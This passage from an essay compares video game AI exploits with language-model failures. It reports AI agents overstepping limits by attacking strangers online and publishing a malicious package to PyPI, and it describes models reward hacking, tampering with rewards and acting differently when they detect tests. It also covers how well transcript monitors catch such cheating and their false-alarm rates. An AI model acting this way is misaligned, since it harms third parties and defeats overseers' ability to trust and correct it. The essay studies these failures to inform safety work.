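Mythos 5 could state the relevant judgement and act against it, which no game character could do. City-Swimmer, the thief in *Oblivion*, has a responsibility score and a mealtime, but nothing in her software represents what Bethesda wanted from her or what a theft does to its victim, so she has neither to disregard.

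This doesn't establish why the model acted as it did. It may have weighed the harm and gone ahead, or it may never have applied its judgement in the middle of a long technical task. It may also have disbelieved what it was told, since one might expect the victims in a hacking exercise to be invented. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and identified two recurring problems that match these possibilities. One is biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

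### What a game developer would recognise

Much of this would be familiar to the people who found a dead dwarf in their menu. AISI knew its agents could reach the internet but evidently assumed they would not attack strangers there, much as Bullfrog had assumed its imps would leave the scenery alone.

Proxies also fail in general-purpose AI much as they do in games. METR once gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks from a study of experienced programmers. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a review by hand. Passing tests is a proxy for good code, just as avoiding collisions was a proxy for sportsmanship in *Gran Turismo*, where Sony AI also needed people to judge the result. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* presents four small "vulnerability games" for language models, with loopholes that included a proxy measure and a chance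 to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

Patches also tend to fix only the case somebody noticed. Epic corrected Vader's swearing but had to correct another reply separately. The fan-made patch for *Oblivion* saved only City-Swimmer. Similarly, safety training in Anthropic's experiment improved behaviour in chats, but the problem remained in agent work. Dharna and colleagues argue that the newer systems still suffer from both flawed rewards and unstated constraints, and that greater capability can make both problems worse.

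So advice that works regardless of what the agent knows transfers best. An agent without an internet connection can't pressure a stranger on GitHub, just as the imps couldn't dig through the wall around the dwarf's cage. Similarly, if the game's records determine whether a gift is given, a sentence in brackets can't change the outcome.

### What studios have that others lack

Bullfrog could build its wall because it owned everything on both sides of it. A studio creates the terrain, physics and laws of its game, and can change any of them when a character misuses them. But an assistant that books travel or maintains software works with systems that belong to other people. Its developer can limit which of those systems it reaches, but each limit makes it less useful. AISI left the internet open because it wanted to see what the models could really do.

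Studios can also reverse what happens in their games. A villager killed in *Where Winds Meet* soon comes back, and Frontier could take back its NPCs' upgraded weapons in *Elite Dangerous*. But a maintainer who has installed malicious code can't undo what it has already done. The incident that most concerned Anthropic was one in which Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python software.

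The size of the harm a failure causes affects how people learn from it. Bethesda could find some of its NPCs' murders funny, and Soren Johnson could argue for leaving an exploit in *Civilization* if players enjoyed it. Because the harm is usually small, studios can release a game, watch what millions of players do and fix the worst problems. This approach has limits even in games. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a legal complaint about the use of AI to portray Vader, a hotfix to the character's vocabulary could not resolve its objection.

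A quick patch may also be harder to make for a general-purpose model. A developer can change what a game's planner does by raising the cost of theft, and can read the new value. Training a language model against a bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader checks in that setting. Højmark and colleagues worry about this because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward and leaves training nothing to correct.

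### Does it help that the model knows what you meant?

The best argument against using game stories as a guide is that the systems in them didn't understand their tasks. The boat agent had only its score to learn from, whereas a language model has learned from text about boat races that winning means crossing the line first. That text also covers much of what designers used to leave unstated, such as that a race has an end or that a guard shouldn't leave his post to eat. If specification failure arises because people can't write everything down, a model that can fill in the rest removes a good part of the problem.

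A modern assistant's grasp of ordinary language probably does remove part of the specification problem. Nobody has to explain to it that "clean up this folder" doesn't mean deleting everything in it, whereas a planner would need a precondition for every file. The evidence from METR, AISI and Højmark's team is about the part that remains. In their cases, the model could already describe the intent, and the late version of o3 recognized that it had made a promise, so a better description would not obviously have helped.

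When a game agent cheats, it makes sense to ask what the specification left out. With a language model, the designer first has to find out whether it misunderstood the instructions or understood them and cheated anyway, because only a misunderstanding calls for clearer instructions. The studios' experience is of limited help here, since they never had to make this distinction.

A model's understanding also weakens playtesting, the method studios rely on most. A search like the one in *NHL 26* can miss exploits, but the trained forward shoots the same way whether or not a tester is watching. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which a model identifies a stated preference as a trap and answers accordingly, which is one reason they planted beliefs through training instead of writing them into the prompt. When AISI replayed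 its scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less and their output more often identified the scenario as a test. The models may have improved, become better at noticing tests, or both.

Developers can at least review what an agent did, as Foerster's team did when it found its *StarCraft* soldiers outside the battlefield. METR had language models read its collected transcripts and flag reward hacking. The best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the cases while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest runs. Letting the monitors read the models' private reasoning made little difference. METR thinks the reason is that such cheating has to show up in the agent's actions, for example in its code.

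Those figures are good, but people would still have many transcripts to read. Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's runs involves a hack, and a monitor catches 85 percent of them. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 85 of the 100 hacks along with 495 of the 9,900 runs without one. Only about one alarm in seven would be real, and the monitor would miss 15 hacks. Someone would have to read all 580 flagged transcripts and decide which contain cheating, much as a tester at EA has to decide which goals are unfair.
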